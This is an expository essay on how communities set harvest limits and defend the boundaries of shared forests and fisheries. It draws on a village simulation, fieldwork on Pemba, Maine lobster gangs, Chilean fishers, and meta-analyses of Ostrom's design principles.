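The three fishers began with an agreement, but real groups have to establish limits on harvesting and start guarding their boundaries. Jeffrey Andrews, Matt Clark, Vicken Hillis and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder published a computer simulation in 2024 that shows how both might develop from open access.

In 2010 a forest programme came to 18 wards on Pemba, an island off the coast of Tanzania. It was part of REDD+, an international scheme that pays communities in poorer countries to slow deforestation. Each ward received an agreement that defined who could use its forest and let it set limits on cutting. Communities without agreements soon complained that people from communities that had them were stealing their trees. Conservationists call it leakage when protecting one forest shifts the cutting to another.

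The simulation has 100 villages of 30 people on a square grid, and each village has its own patch of forest or fishing water. No ruler works out the best policy. At the start nobody patrols, so anybody can harvest anywhere. A round goes like this:

1. Each villager has a private opinion about how much a member should be allowed to take. The village adopts the median opinion as its limit.
2. Villagers choose how much to contribute to two kinds of inspection. Patrols look for outsiders, and monitors check whether members have exceeded the limit. If contributions to patrols average half the maximum, an outsider has a 50 per cent chance of inspection.
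3. Villagers divide their time between harvesting and other work. They may harvest at home or go to another village's patch, and those who travel pick the best-stocked patch they know about.
4. An outsider whom a patrol inspects loses her whole harvest. A member whom a monitor inspects loses hers only if she took more than the limit. The villagers who paid for that kind of inspection share what it seizes.
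5. Each villager looks at the earnings of a few others, in her own village or sometimes in another, and copies all the habits and opinions of the most successful one if that person earned more than she did. She occasionally makes a mistake in copying. The resource then regrows, fastest when it stands at half its capacity.

Sensible harvest limits spread only after villages had closed their boundaries. Where outsiders came and went freely, they took whatever a careful village had saved, so its people earned no more than those of a careless one. Nobody had a reason to copy the careful village, and limits drifted at random. Villagers could also avoid a strict limit at home by harvesting in a neighbouring village, so limits became fully effective only after the neighbouring villages had closed their boundaries too.

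Boundaries also helped when a village was harvesting nearly as much as its patch could regrow. A few unexpected outsiders could push the total past that amount and start a collapse. Fixing the number of users made the harvest more predictable, and villages were then more likely to find a limit that lasted.

Guarding a boundary is a public good, and patrols rarely became established when patrollers received nothing for the work, but they did when patrollers could keep what they seized. Patrolling for seizures was most profitable at the start, when the forests were full and outsiders were numerous.

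The same incentive made support for patrols rise and fall. When there were more outsiders, patrols seized more, so more villagers joined them. The patrols then deterred outsiders, seizures fell, villagers stopped contributing, and the outsiders came back. Ecologists see similar cycles in predator and prey numbers. If the stock fell too far, seizures no longer covered the cost of patrolling even when outsiders were common, and patrols could stop altogether. Support for monitoring fellow members also rose and fell, since it too depended partly on what monitors could confiscate.

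Once the boundaries held, it mattered a great deal whom villagers copied. The top earner in any one village is likely to be someone who takes too much and leaves the monitoring to others. If people copy only their fellow villagers, they copy her, and the whole village grows poorer. The Max Planck Society's *The cultural evolution of collective property rights* describes a group that looks only at its own performance as "often doomed". Villagers who also look at other villages may notice that an ordinary member of a well-run village earns more than the most successful cheat in a ruined one. Sustainable limits became more likely to spread as more villagers learned from other villages. Very high rates of outside learning lowered earnings again, because the villages became so alike that little was left to learn.

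Copying rich neighbours has a drawback, because it initially spreads heavier cutting. While a patch holds more than half its capacity, a village that harvests more earns more, and so do its members. A member's interest starts to conflict with her village's only when the stock has fallen to about half. The village must then cut back quickly, and it can do so only if another village has kept a stricter limit for it to copy.

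The claim that boundaries must come first applies only to groups whose neighbours take from them. Andrews and his co-authors also chose settings in which the resource collapses unless a village finds a sustainable limit, so the simulation cannot show how often real forests need such a limit. The simulated patrollers confiscate timber without a fight, though the researchers note that confrontations have drawbacks. The simulated villages also never negotiate with one another, which real villages might try before patrolling.

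### Evidence from Pemba

Clark, Hamad and colleagues (2024) then looked for the same pattern among people who live beside Pemba's mangroves, in *Effects of perceptions of forest change and intergroup competition on community-based conservation*. They surveyed 423 adults in 43 of the island's 49 wards with mangrove forest, after picking five men and five women at random from each ward's household register and dropping seven incomplete responses. Each participant marked on a map where the mangroves had thinned over the past year, estimated how many outsiders came to cut wood each week, and proposed a monthly limit on bundles of firewood for everyone in the community, including themselves.

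The table shows the limits that their statistical model predicts for an otherwise average villager, in bundles a month.

| Share of mangrove area that seemed to be thinning | Limit if she saw no theft | Limit if she saw the most theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 1.26 |
| Half | 2.37 | 2.75 |
| All | 2.05 | 6.07 |

Among people who saw no theft, those who thought the forest was declining wanted somewhat tighter limits, but among people who saw a lot of theft, they wanted much looser ones. Clark and colleagues interpret this as a race to take what was left, and estimate a 98 per cent probability that theft shifted the response in this direction. However, the separate figures are rough, with a 90 per cent range of 2.34 to 15.50 around the limit of 6.07 bundles.

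Theft seems to have undermined restraint mainly when people also thought the trees were disappearing. The villagers in the first row, who saw heavy theft but an intact forest, proposed the tightest limit of all, though this figure is uncertain too. The survey recorded what people said they wanted at one point in time, so it cannot show that theft changed anybody's mind or that anyone cut more wood.

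Patrolling matched the simulation less closely. People who saw more theft were not clearly more likely to patrol, and those among them who did patrol did not go out more often than other patrollers. An average man had a 37 per cent chance of reporting that he patrolled, and an average woman 17 per cent. Members of conservation committees were more likely than other people to report patrolling. Patrols take place at night among sharp mangrove shoots, and a patroller may have to report a friend or relative. Clark and colleagues suggest that most people leave the job to those with some official standing.

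Conservation committees did seem to respond to theft. *2025 Distinguished Lecture in Anthropology by Dr. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder* describes five years of visits to 42 of them. Where outsiders stole more, committees did more to mark boundaries, patrol, make arrests and report cases to the authorities. Borgerhoff Mulder warned that cause and effect are hard to separate, because theft provokes patrols and patrols reduce theft. In the simulation, data from a single point in time can show a positive link between theft and patrols, a negative one or none, depending on where the villages are in the cycle. The survey and the committee visits are therefore harder to count for or against the theory, and only long records from many villages could settle the question.

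The carbon money cannot explain why the forest agreements also spread, since the promised payments never arrived. By 2024, according to Borgerhoff Mulder, 23 wards had full agreements, others were working towards one, and ten more had asked for one. One ward was surrounded by a neighbour that already had an agreement. It wanted the same powers so that it could keep that neighbour's people out of its forest, and it got them.

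Two versions of the simulation help to explain why restraint among members can depend on keeping others out. In one, a single village suffered theft from a single neighbour. The village put more into keeping people out, but its own harvest rules weakened, and the researchers could hardly find a level of theft that prompted patrols without making restraint pointless. In the other, theft spread until many villages were all stealing from one another. They then built strong boundaries, which gave their internal rules room to develop.

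No one has yet measured a benefit to the trees. Satellite images from 2010 to 2018 showed no more forest in the original 18 wards than their slope, population and distance from towns would predict. The missing payments may be one reason. Borgerhoff Mulder also blamed the government, which has let investors take over land that communities were protecting. When a village can turn away its neighbours but not a hotel developer, its boundary is incomplete and its residents have less reason to save their trees.

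The group's later theory suggests more limits on what a village can achieve by defending itself. *Adaptive responses to inter-group competition over natural resources* (Andrews, Hillis and colleagues, 2025) models how communities cope when a neighbour's conservation policy pushes cutting onto their land. The damage depends on the health of the forest, what the thieves stand to gain and what other work is available. Stopping all of it may take more resources than a village has. The village's response may lead to strict property rights, but it may also set off cycles in the forest or push the cutting onto somebody else's land.

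*Pemba (Zanzibar, Tanzania)*, the researchers' summary from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, calls borders "a necessary but insufficient precondition" of sustainable management. It is easy to accept that borders are insufficient, since the three fishers with no outsiders still overfished until they agreed to stop. The evidence that borders are necessary comes from models that assume competing neighbours and from fieldwork by one team on one crowded island. The team is now developing randomised trials of whether small loans can strengthen community institutions, which could provide better evidence about cause and effect.

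It is also studying how several villages jointly govern the island's largest remaining stand of old coastal forest. Keeping one another out may not be the best choice for communities that share a resource. In *Long‐distance Friends and Collective Action in Fisheries Management*, Smith, Pisor and colleagues (2025) question the common view that friendships across community boundaries undermine management. They argue that when several communities fish the same waters, such friendships could create the trust needed to manage those waters together. Members might then do better to bring neighboring villagers into the agreement, like the fourth boat that comes back every year.

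## How outsiders are kept out and what it costs

To keep outsiders away, somebody has to watch the water or the forest and confront people who have no right to be there. The rest of the group benefits whether or not they help. Some groups do this for generations, while others have a legal right to exclude outsiders but hardly use it. One reason is that some resources are more worth the effort than others.

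### When a territory is worth defending

Biologists first argued that an animal gains from holding a territory only if the extra food is worth more than the time, energy and risk of driving rivals away. A territory that meets this condition is economically defendable. In 1978 the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied the idea to humans, arguing that people are most likely to defend land where food is both dense and predictable.

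In *Territoriality among Human Foragers*, Cashdan (1983) explains why both conditions matter. When food is sparse, a group needs more land, and more land takes longer to patrol. On land a quarter as rich, a group needs four times the area, and the boundary of a square territory becomes twice as long. At some point, guarding the land takes more effort than it is worth. At the other extreme, food may be so plentiful that nobody competes for it. Biologists have found both limits among nectar-feeding birds, which defend flowers only when the flowers are neither too scarce nor too abundant. Predictability matters because a group gains little from guarding a place if the food may be somewhere else by the time anyone needs it.

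The Vedda, foragers in Sri Lanka, fitted the theory well. Each band's territory was small, about two or three hours' walk across. Where no natural feature marked the edge, the Vedda carved a man with a drawn bow into tree trunks. One traveller reported that an archer stopped him at a border, questioned him, and made him wait until an elder sent word. An escort then took him to the far side, where he waited again for the next band's permission. The Vedda might shoot an intruder, but they seldom quarrelled over trespass because everyone knew where the borders were.

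Later tests gave the theory partial support. *An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* (2014) used a large ethnographic database to compare it with a rival model. Foragers were more likely to invest in owning territory where the population was denser, where they got more of their food from fishing, and where there was more warfare. Both models predicted these patterns, so the results don't show which model is better. Parker, Parker and Codding (2019), in *When to defend?*, argue that defendability leaves some cases unexplained and that researchers should also consider how profitable a resource is to harvest.

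### Asking permission

Many foragers live on land too large to patrol. In Australia, territories ranged from about 400 square miles in rich woodland to four times that in the desert, and anyone who spent the day walking the edge would have had no time to find food. Cashdan argued that such foragers guard entry to the group rather than to the land, which she called social boundary defence, as opposed to the perimeter defence of the Vedda. Visitors to an Australian group went through an elaborate greeting ceremony, after which they could use everyday resources on the same terms as their hosts. If visitors skipped the ceremony, the hosts took it as a sign of hostility and might attack.

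Cashdan argues that visitors ask permission because sneaking in is a poor strategy on a large, dry territory. A stranger doesn't know where the residents are finding water and edible roots that year. The trip is so long that it is worth making only if he stays for some time, which makes the residents more likely to notice him. He may also need to come back in another bad year, or receive his hosts on his own land. When he asks, the hosts can send him to a part of the territory where he won't compete with them. A man in the central Kalahari told Cashdan that the owners never refuse permission, but may tell newcomers "which side to use and which side not to use".

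This kind of defence requires people to greet visitors and maintain friendships, and that work doesn't grow with the size of the territory. Cashdan used this to explain why, contrary to the simpler theory, the least tolerant of four San (Bushman) groups in the Kalahari lived where food was sparsest and least predictable. The !Ko had about 325 millimetres of rain a year, which varied by 50 to 70 per cent, while the more tolerant !Kung had about 400 millimetres, which varied by 25 to 30 per cent. Cashdan warned that different researchers had studied the four groups and that few of their figures were comparable.

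Asking permission works less well for anything valuable that a thief can carry off in a day, such as salt, game or timber. Villages that own such things often use guards. In the Japanese villages that Margaret McKean studied, detectives patrolled the commons in pairs on horseback, looking for unauthorised users. Some villages treated this as one of the most respected jobs for a young man, and others made all eligible men take turns. The detectives could demand cash and sake from the people they caught, and the village charged a fine before it returned an offender's horse and tools. Offenders therefore paid part of the cost of guarding, much as they did in the simulation of a hundred villages.

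### The lobster gangs of Maine

Lobstermen in Maine defend their fishing grounds themselves, using illegal means. To fish from a harbour, a lobsterman needed a state licence and the acceptance of the men who fished there. James Acheson, an American anthropologist who began studying the lobstermen in the 1970s, called these groups harbour gangs. A newcomer had the best chance of acceptance if he had grown up in the town, came from a fishing family and had started as a boy with a few traps close to shore. Older men with other jobs could expect more hostility. Once accepted, a lobsterman had to leave other people's traps alone and keep his own inside the gang's territory.

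An intruder usually got a warning first. Somebody would tie two half hitches of rope around his buoy or leave the door of his trap open. If he stayed, somebody would cut the line between buoy and trap, leaving the trap on the seabed, where he was unlikely to find it. The person who cut it generally told nobody. Cutting gear is a crime, and the director of Maine's Lobster Institute told the Bangor Daily News that anyone caught interfering with another man's gear automatically loses his licence for three years. Secrecy also made it harder for the victim to know whom to punish in return. Whoever cut the line took these risks alone, though the whole gang benefited.

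Sometimes the violence spreads. According to the Brown Political Review, cut traps, death threats and vandalism led the authorities to impose a 90-day emergency curfew on Portland Harbor in 1993. In a later dispute between Deer Isle and Mount Desert Island, 15 lobstermen had about $350,000 worth of equipment lost or damaged. Witnesses seldom come forward because they expect retribution and further losses.

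Acheson distinguished two kinds of territory. In what he called nucleated areas, a gang strongly defended the water near its harbour, but its claim weakened with distance, and boats from several harbours mixed farther out. In perimeter-defended areas, mostly around islands, the gang defended the whole length of a sharp boundary. These gangs also admitted fewer newcomers, and some of them limited the number of traps each member could set.

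Acheson found that perimeter-defended areas had fewer boats for their size than the areas he compared them with. Each trap caught more lobsters, the lobsters were larger on average, and the men who fished there earned more. This is some of the most direct evidence that defending a boundary benefits the fishers inside it, but it comes from comparing different places, and island waters may differ from mainland waters in other ways. Fewer boats would also raise each man's earnings even if no one held back, as in the effort model.

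It is harder to credit the gangs with the condition of the whole fishery. Acheson's *Capturing the Commons* describes it as one of the most successful in the world, with stable catches after the Second World War followed by record highs. Petersen's *The Lobster Gangs of Maine in a changing fishery* reports landings of more than 132 million pounds in 2016 and attributes the fishery's survival partly to voluntary trap limits and to cutting a notch in the tails of breeding females so that other lobstermen can recognise them. Both practices protect lobsters regardless of where the territorial lines run.

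Boundaries also move. Another study titled *Capturing the Commons* describes the old system as completely decentralised, with boundaries that changed when one gang out-competed another or took over the waters of islanders who had moved to the mainland. Larger boats then allowed many men to set traps offshore, where claims had been weak or absent. Cardoso (2020) found that lobstermen from Bar Harbor, who had controlled most of Frenchman Bay, lost a large part of it to newer harbours over two decades as the number of licence holders rose sharply.

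### Students who could fine poachers

Field studies can't easily measure how much poaching a group prevents, since successful poachers avoid notice, but researchers in a laboratory can count every unit taken. De Geest, Stranlund and Spraggon (2017), in *Deterring poaching of a common pool resource*, tested whether a group could manage its own harvests while keeping outsiders away. De Geest (2017) gives the full design in *Three Essays on Defending Common-Pool Resources*.

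The researchers divided 96 students into groups of eight, each with five insiders and three outsiders, who played for 15 rounds. In each round, every player could use up to 12 units of effort to harvest a shared resource. A player earned 88.8 + 2(12 − *g*) + *g*(31 − 0.4*G*), where *g* was the player's own effort and *G* was the total effort of all eight players. The insiders could talk online before every second round. After each harvest, they could fine one another, or any outsider whose harvest they could see, paying 1 experimental dollar for every 3 they took away. The outsiders could not talk or fine anyone.

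As with the three fishers, restraint was worth little unless the insiders also kept the outsiders away:

| What the insiders manage to do | Predicted earnings of each insider per round |
|---|---|
| Neither restrain themselves nor deter outsiders | 138.90 |
| Restrain themselves only | 139.45 |
| Deter outsiders only | 172.80 |
| Both | 217.93 |

Restraint adds 0.55 to an insider's earnings if outsiders are free to harvest, and 45.13 if they stay away. But fining outsiders is expensive, and each insider would rather the others paid for it.

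Some groups could see none of the outsiders' harvests, some could see the harvest of one outsider chosen at random each round, and the rest could see all three outsiders' harvests.

| Outsiders visible | Average insider harvest | Average outsider harvest | Share of poaching gains that fines removed | Share needed to deter a self-interested poacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 6.83 | – | – |
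| One of three | 6.10 | 7.98 | 40% | 300% |
| All three | 5.76 | 5.99 | 13% | 100% |

The fines were much too small. Only one outsider in three was visible, so a fine had to take away three times the gain to make poaching unprofitable on average. The insiders also fined outsiders only for larger harvests. One insider wrote in the chat that the fines were there "just to zing anyone who gets greedy".

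Partial visibility made matters worse. Outsiders who faced no fines took less than they profitably could have, while those who faced occasional random fines took more and more as the rounds passed. De Geest suspected that the fines weakened the outsiders' willingness to hold back. In the last eight rounds, insiders in the partial-visibility groups earned almost exactly what theory predicts for people who neither limit their own harvests nor deter poaching. Full visibility helped insiders coordinate their harvests, but poaching was not significantly lower than with no visibility. Only four groups played each version, so the averages are rough.

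The insiders were fairly good at limiting their own harvests but poor at deterring outsiders. Within a group, the people who harvested less than average imposed at least 80 per cent of the fines on outsiders, and two of the five insiders typically imposed most of them. So the members who gave up the most income by harvesting less also paid the most for defence. In another of De Geest's experiments, some groups conserved a common-pool resource and others paid into a public good, and outsiders could steal from both. The groups with the common-pool resource produced more for outsiders to steal, but the groups with the public good defended theirs better.

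The students in the 2017 experiment may have held back because nobody had told them the resource was theirs. In *Ours, Not Yours*, De Geest, Kidwai and Portillo gave insiders an exclusive right to the resource, which some received at random and others earned by doing well at a tedious computer task. Insiders who had earned the right fined poachers more often and more heavily, and the worst poaching fell. But they still ignored small thefts, and their fines remained too low. When insiders could not fine anybody, outsiders took about as much from those who had earned the right as from those who had received it at random.

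### Chilean fishers and the state's fines

The most valuable species on the seabed where Chile's small-scale fishers work is the loco, a large sea snail sold as Chilean abalone. After attempts to regulate the catch failed in the 1980s, the government began giving fishers' organisations exclusive rights to the shellfish in particular areas. *New marine commons along the Chilean coast* notes that the fishers cannot transfer these rights. The organisations may discipline their own members but have no legal power to penalise outsiders. They can only report poachers, and the government decides whether to prosecute.

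In *Managing and Defending the Commons*, Chavez, Murphy and Stranlund (2018) ran an experiment with such fishers and with university students. Players caught poaching paid a fixed fine, as if to the state. The researchers varied who did the inspecting. When the state inspected so rarely that theory predicted no effect, poaching still fell significantly. Giving the job to the fishers, or having them share it with the state, changed poaching little. The students behaved much like the fishers, which makes the laboratory results from Massachusetts somewhat more credible.

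*Co-enforcement of Common Pool Resources* (Chávez, Murphy and Stranlund, 2019) reports a second experiment, on whether a larger fine or a vote would help. The researchers recruited 234 people from fishing communities in southern Chile and divided them into groups of six. In each group, three insiders owned a zone that began with 100 locos. The other three had a smaller zone but could poach from the first. Each person could take six locos a round, worth 200 pesos apiece. After the harvest, the insiders' stock grew by one loco for every ten that remained, and their zone closed once the stock fell below 40.

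The insiders paid for guarding by buying red chips at 100 pesos each. Every outsider then drew from a bag of 18 red and green chips, and one who drew red paid a fine for each loco he had poached. With six red chips in the bag and a fine of 650 pesos, the expected fine was about 217 pesos per loco, more than the 200 pesos a loco was worth. When the fine was 1,300 pesos, three red chips gave the same expected fine. In some groups each insider decided separately how many chips to buy, and in others a vote bound all three to buy the same number.

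Compared with groups that had no guarding at all, the results were as follows:

| How insiders bought chips, and the fine per loco | Change in poaching per outsider (locos) | Change in harvest per insider (locos) | Change in earnings per insider after paying for chips (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, 650 pesos | −11.4 | +10.5 | +1,348 |
| Separately, 1,300 pesos | −9.3 | +13.5 | +773 |
| By vote, 650 pesos | −10.2 | +10.3 | +750 |
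| By vote, 1,300 pesos | −5.9 | +6.7 | +240 |

Guarding backed by state fines clearly reduced poaching and let insiders harvest more. But insiders spent much of the gain on the chips, and only the first increase in their earnings was clearly larger than chance would explain. Neither the larger fine nor the vote reduced poaching any further. With the larger fine, insiders bought enough chips to make poaching unprofitable, but outsiders kept poaching and lost money on average, especially the men. Real poachers might give up after a few bad months, but an experiment lasting an afternoon can't show this.

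Fewer people may want to help guard a resource when guarding it costs more. In a later experiment, reported in *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions*, Chilean fishers often formed coalitions to manage and defend a resource even when they could not deter poachers. These coalitions tended to be smaller when monitoring was more expensive.

About 90 per cent of the fishers in the 2019 experiment said that their organisation actively watched for poachers in their own fishing areas, and 45 per cent said that members did so at their own expense. Some patrols have ended in killings. In 2014 a public programme in the Los Lagos region began paying for faster patrol boats, searchlights and radios so that fishers could find poachers and call the authorities.

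### When a stronger power upholds the boundary

Los Lagos fishers can chase a poacher, but they need a prosecutor to have him punished. Ostrom's seventh principle, that governments leave members free to make their own rules, concerns this dependence on outside authority. Members with that freedom can do most of the enforcement themselves. But if officials insist that only they may make rules, anyone the members turn away can ask those officials to overrule the members.

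The lobster gangs lasted without official recognition, but their methods work mainly against other lobstermen. Groups have more trouble excluding intruders who are richer or have the law on their side. The fishers of Valença could not keep out crews whose nets the government had helped to finance, and villagers on Pemba could not stop investors whom the state had let in. Most communities can keep such people out only if a stronger power upholds the boundary.

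Ostrom observed, in her chapter in Ingram and Hong, that legal systems based on Roman law tend to give users less freedom to create their own property rights than those based on English common law, although people in remote places often establish rules anyway. Officials may not recognise these rules because no document records them. Conservation programmes have sometimes replaced them with central management, and in some cases the damage to the ecosystem increased.

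Ostrom had described the same problem in *Governing the Commons*. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had controlled, partly because officials believed that villagers could not look after them. The villagers lost their authority to keep others out, but the states could not hire enough foresters to do it, and poorly paid foresters accepted bribes. Forests that had belonged to a limited group became open access in practice. These cases are the clearest evidence of what withdrawing support can do, though the governments took away the villagers' power to manage the forests along with their power to exclude outsiders.

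The state can also fail to enforce a group's legal right to exclude outsiders. The organisations that held Chile's fishing areas did not regularly monitor roughly a third of them, even though guarding improved productivity. Pannell Discussions' *Why do fishers in Chile put up with poachers?* describes a survey by the economist Katrina Davis, who had considered the cost of patrols, fear of violence and reluctance to report neighbours as possible reasons. She found that the main reason was the state's failure to act. Fishers believed that the courts did not take poaching seriously enough. In the 2019 survey, a quarter of the fishers expected that a poacher they reported to the authorities would go unpunished.

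More enforcement by the state does not always help. South Africa created a special force to protect its abalone, but De Geest reports that the government failed to supervise it. Some of the force's members began working with the poachers, who sold their catch to drug cartels that wanted control of the coast.

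## Whether commons with clear boundaries succeed more often

Guarding a boundary takes money and sleepless nights, and sometimes leads to deaths, so it matters whether commons with clear boundaries succeed more often than those without. Ostrom's original cases can't settle this because she chose commons that had survived. A proper comparison needs enough cases of both success and failure.

### Counting successes and failures

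In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) made the best-known attempt to test Ostrom's principles against other research. They searched databases, journals and the commons library at Ostrom's workshop in Indiana for relevant studies published after 1990, and graded the 91 they found from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33. The boundary principle drew more criticism than any other, mostly from scholars who thought it too rigid.

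The more detailed studies described 77 cases, each covering one or more communities managing a resource in a particular area. A case counted as a success if its author reported good long-term environmental management, and as a failure if its author reported a clear breakdown in collective action and management. The coders also recorded whether each of Ostrom's eight principles was present or absent. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven, so user boundaries and resource boundaries were coded separately. They left an entry blank if the text was ambiguous or didn't address the principle, and they followed the author's impression when it differed from their own.

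Many cases were missing several pieces of data, so Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately, using the cases that had data on it. The table starts with the principles most closely associated with success.

| Principle | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits match what members contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 |
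| Monitors are members or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Clear user boundary | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 0.69 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0.63 |
| Somebody monitors users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| Members can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Penalties that start small | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
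| Clear resource boundary | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 0.31 |
| Government respects members' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Smaller units sit within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.26 |

About four in five cases with a clear user boundary succeeded, compared with one in twelve cases without one. A clear resource boundary was a much weaker sign of success.

The effect size is the phi coefficient. It is 0 if a principle and success are unrelated, and 1 if every case with the principle succeeds and every case without it fails. For user boundaries, with 33 successes and 30 failures, it is (31 × 22 − 8 × 2) / √(39 × 24 × 33 × 30), or 0.69. The published effect sizes for benefits that match contributions (0.63) and rules that suit local conditions (0.74) do not match the published counts, so the table gives recalculated values for those two.

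Cox and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, to check how often chance alone would produce such gaps. If the 33 successes were distributed at random among the 63 cases, the 39 cases with clear user boundaries would include about 20 successes on average, and would include 31 or more fewer than once in 10,000 tries. For resource boundaries, chance would produce the gap about once in 20 tries, which only just meets the usual standard. A two-sided test, which also counts equally unlikely gaps in the opposite direction, raises that figure to about 7 in 100.

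The comparison of user boundaries leaves out 14 of the 77 cases because the boundary or the outcome was unclear. Even if all 14 had contradicted the principle, in whatever mix of failures with clear boundaries and successes without them would weaken it most, the success rate would still have been about 37 percentage points higher with a clear user boundary. The result for resource boundaries is less certain because 35 cases are missing, and they could reverse it.

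### A second team and a stricter standard

In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) re-examined 69 of the same cases, keeping those about irrigation, fishing or forests. They counted a commons as successful only if it showed no ecological deterioration and no problems of conflict or trust, because they worried that one with healthy fish or trees might otherwise count as a success even though its users were in bitter conflict. The coders also asked whether the arrangements were fair, but only to the users, so people who had already lost access did not affect the result.

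By this standard, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed. The successes had an average of 8.7 of the eleven principles and the failures had 4.3. Every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded. Among cases with fewer than six, 30 per cent of the irrigation systems, 20 per cent of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded.

Baggio and colleagues also found clear boundaries more often than the first team had. They judged the user boundary clear in 51 of 67 cases and the resource boundary clear in 60 of 69. Only nine cases lacked a clear resource boundary, so at least 21 of the 30 failures had one. By the same arithmetic, at least 12 had a clear user boundary. Among the failures, the two kinds of boundary occurred together more often than other principles did.

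### Which principles went together

Counting principles does not show which of them matter, or whether one works only in the company of others. Baggio and colleagues therefore used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that the American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987. It works like this:

1. The researcher gives each case a row of yes-or-no entries, one for each principle and one for the outcome.
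2. Cases with the same pattern of principles go together, and the researcher checks whether they had the same outcome.
3. A computer simplifies the patterns. If cases with A, B and C succeed, and cases with A and B but not C also succeed, then C makes no difference there and drops out.

The result is a list of combinations, each of which was enough for success among the cases examined. A principle is necessary if no case succeeded without it.

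Only the 27 cases without any blanks could go straight into this analysis. Most of the successful combinations included a clear resource boundary, benefits that match contributions, monitors who answer to members, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Those four principles were not enough by themselves. One of four further sets had to accompany them:

| Additional principle | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
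|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear user boundary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules suit local conditions | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Members can help change the rules | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody monitors users and the resource | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Penalties that start small | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Government respects members' right to make rules | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller units sit within larger ones | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |

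A clear user boundary is the only one of these principles that appears in all four sets, but Baggio and colleagues thought that other principles did more to separate success from failure. Many failed commons had clear boundaries. They usually lacked rules that suited local conditions and benefits that matched contributions, and often lacked graduated penalties. A clear boundary may therefore be necessary for success but a weak predictor of it. The researchers suggest that a group might have to know its boundaries before it can fit its rules to local conditions. This would agree with the results from the simulated villages, where sensible harvest limits spread only after the boundaries had closed.

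The exact combinations deserve little weight. Eleven yes-or-no principles can combine in 2,048 ways, and 27 cases can cover at most 27 of them. Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 69 cases, first treating every missing entry as an absent principle and then as a present one. The combinations changed enough that the researchers warned against applying any one of them generally.

### Fish that move and trees that stay put

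How much a user boundary mattered seemed to depend on the resource. Baggio and colleagues concluded that boundaries matter most when the resource moves around and people need little fixed equipment to harvest it, as in many fisheries. Monitoring seemed to matter more for forests and irrigation canals. A farmer at the tail of a canal who gets no water can look upstream to see why. Boats scattered across the open sea are harder to watch, and better equipment has let fleets travel farther. Fishers can still agree on which boats may fish, even if they can't check what each one takes.

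The theory of economic defendability suggests that limits on who may fish will be difficult to enforce for species such as tuna, because the shoals move. Fishers who chase moving fish may still gain more than others from such limits, but also find them harder to enforce.

The comparison has little evidence behind it. It includes 20 fisheries, only four of which clearly lacked a user boundary. For 13 of the 20, the coders could not tell whether monitors answered to the members, so at most seven fisheries had complete entries. Baggio and colleagues also compared fisheries, forests and canals as whole groups, without measuring how far each resource moved, and counted oysters as fish along with tuna. They describe the idea as a starting point.

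### How far the coders agreed

Reducing a long field study to yes-or-no answers takes judgement. In *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons*, Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues (2016) measured how consistently the second team did this. Usually three people read each case and answered 57 questions about it, then met to settle on one set of answers. Before these meetings, their agreement was often mediocre. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers generally want at least 0.70. Across 13 coding teams, alpha averaged about 0.65 for the questions on boundaries, 0.57 for overall success and 0.43 for whether smaller units sat within larger ones.

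Coders agreed more about boundaries than about any other principle, which makes the findings on boundaries somewhat more trustworthy than those on the other principles. But the agreement score covers user and resource boundaries together, and one team scored only 0.26. Ratajczyk and colleagues also suspected that forceful debaters had an advantage when the coders met to settle their differences. Cox's team did not have a second person check the coding of every case, and its results often differed from those of Ratajczyk and colleagues.

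Coders also read about a commons' boundary and its fate in the same text. Knowing that a commons collapsed may make them quicker to call its boundary vague, and it may have had the same effect on the researcher who wrote the account. This would strengthen the association between clear boundaries and success even if boundaries had no effect.

The cases are also not a random sample. Researchers picked them for their own reasons, and Cox and colleagues did not state their criteria for including them, which made their results harder for the second team to reproduce. About half of the commons in the sample succeeded, but this share can't be used to estimate how often commons succeed in general. Some communities also appear twice. The Huaorani, who live in the forests of Ecuador, count as one success before the 1990s and one failure afterwards, and so do the fishers of Lake Chilika in India. Fisher's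 test treats these as unrelated cases, so the chance of a fluke is somewhat greater than the published figures.

### Nine cases that broke the pattern

Barnett, Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *An iterative approach to case study analysis*, reread nine cases that did not fit the pattern of commons with more design principles succeeding more often. Five had failed with at least eight principles in place, and four had succeeded with five or fewer.

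Ranvahi, a forest community in India, had well-defined boundaries and patrolled them 24 hours a day. It kept neighbouring villagers out but was lenient with its own members who broke the rules. A nongovernmental organisation working there had discouraged punishments, fearing that they would cause bad feeling and interfere with its other programmes. Members broke the rules more often, those who obeyed them grew resentful, and the coders judged Ranvahi a failure. The case illustrates Ostrom's warning that a closed group can still ruin its resource.

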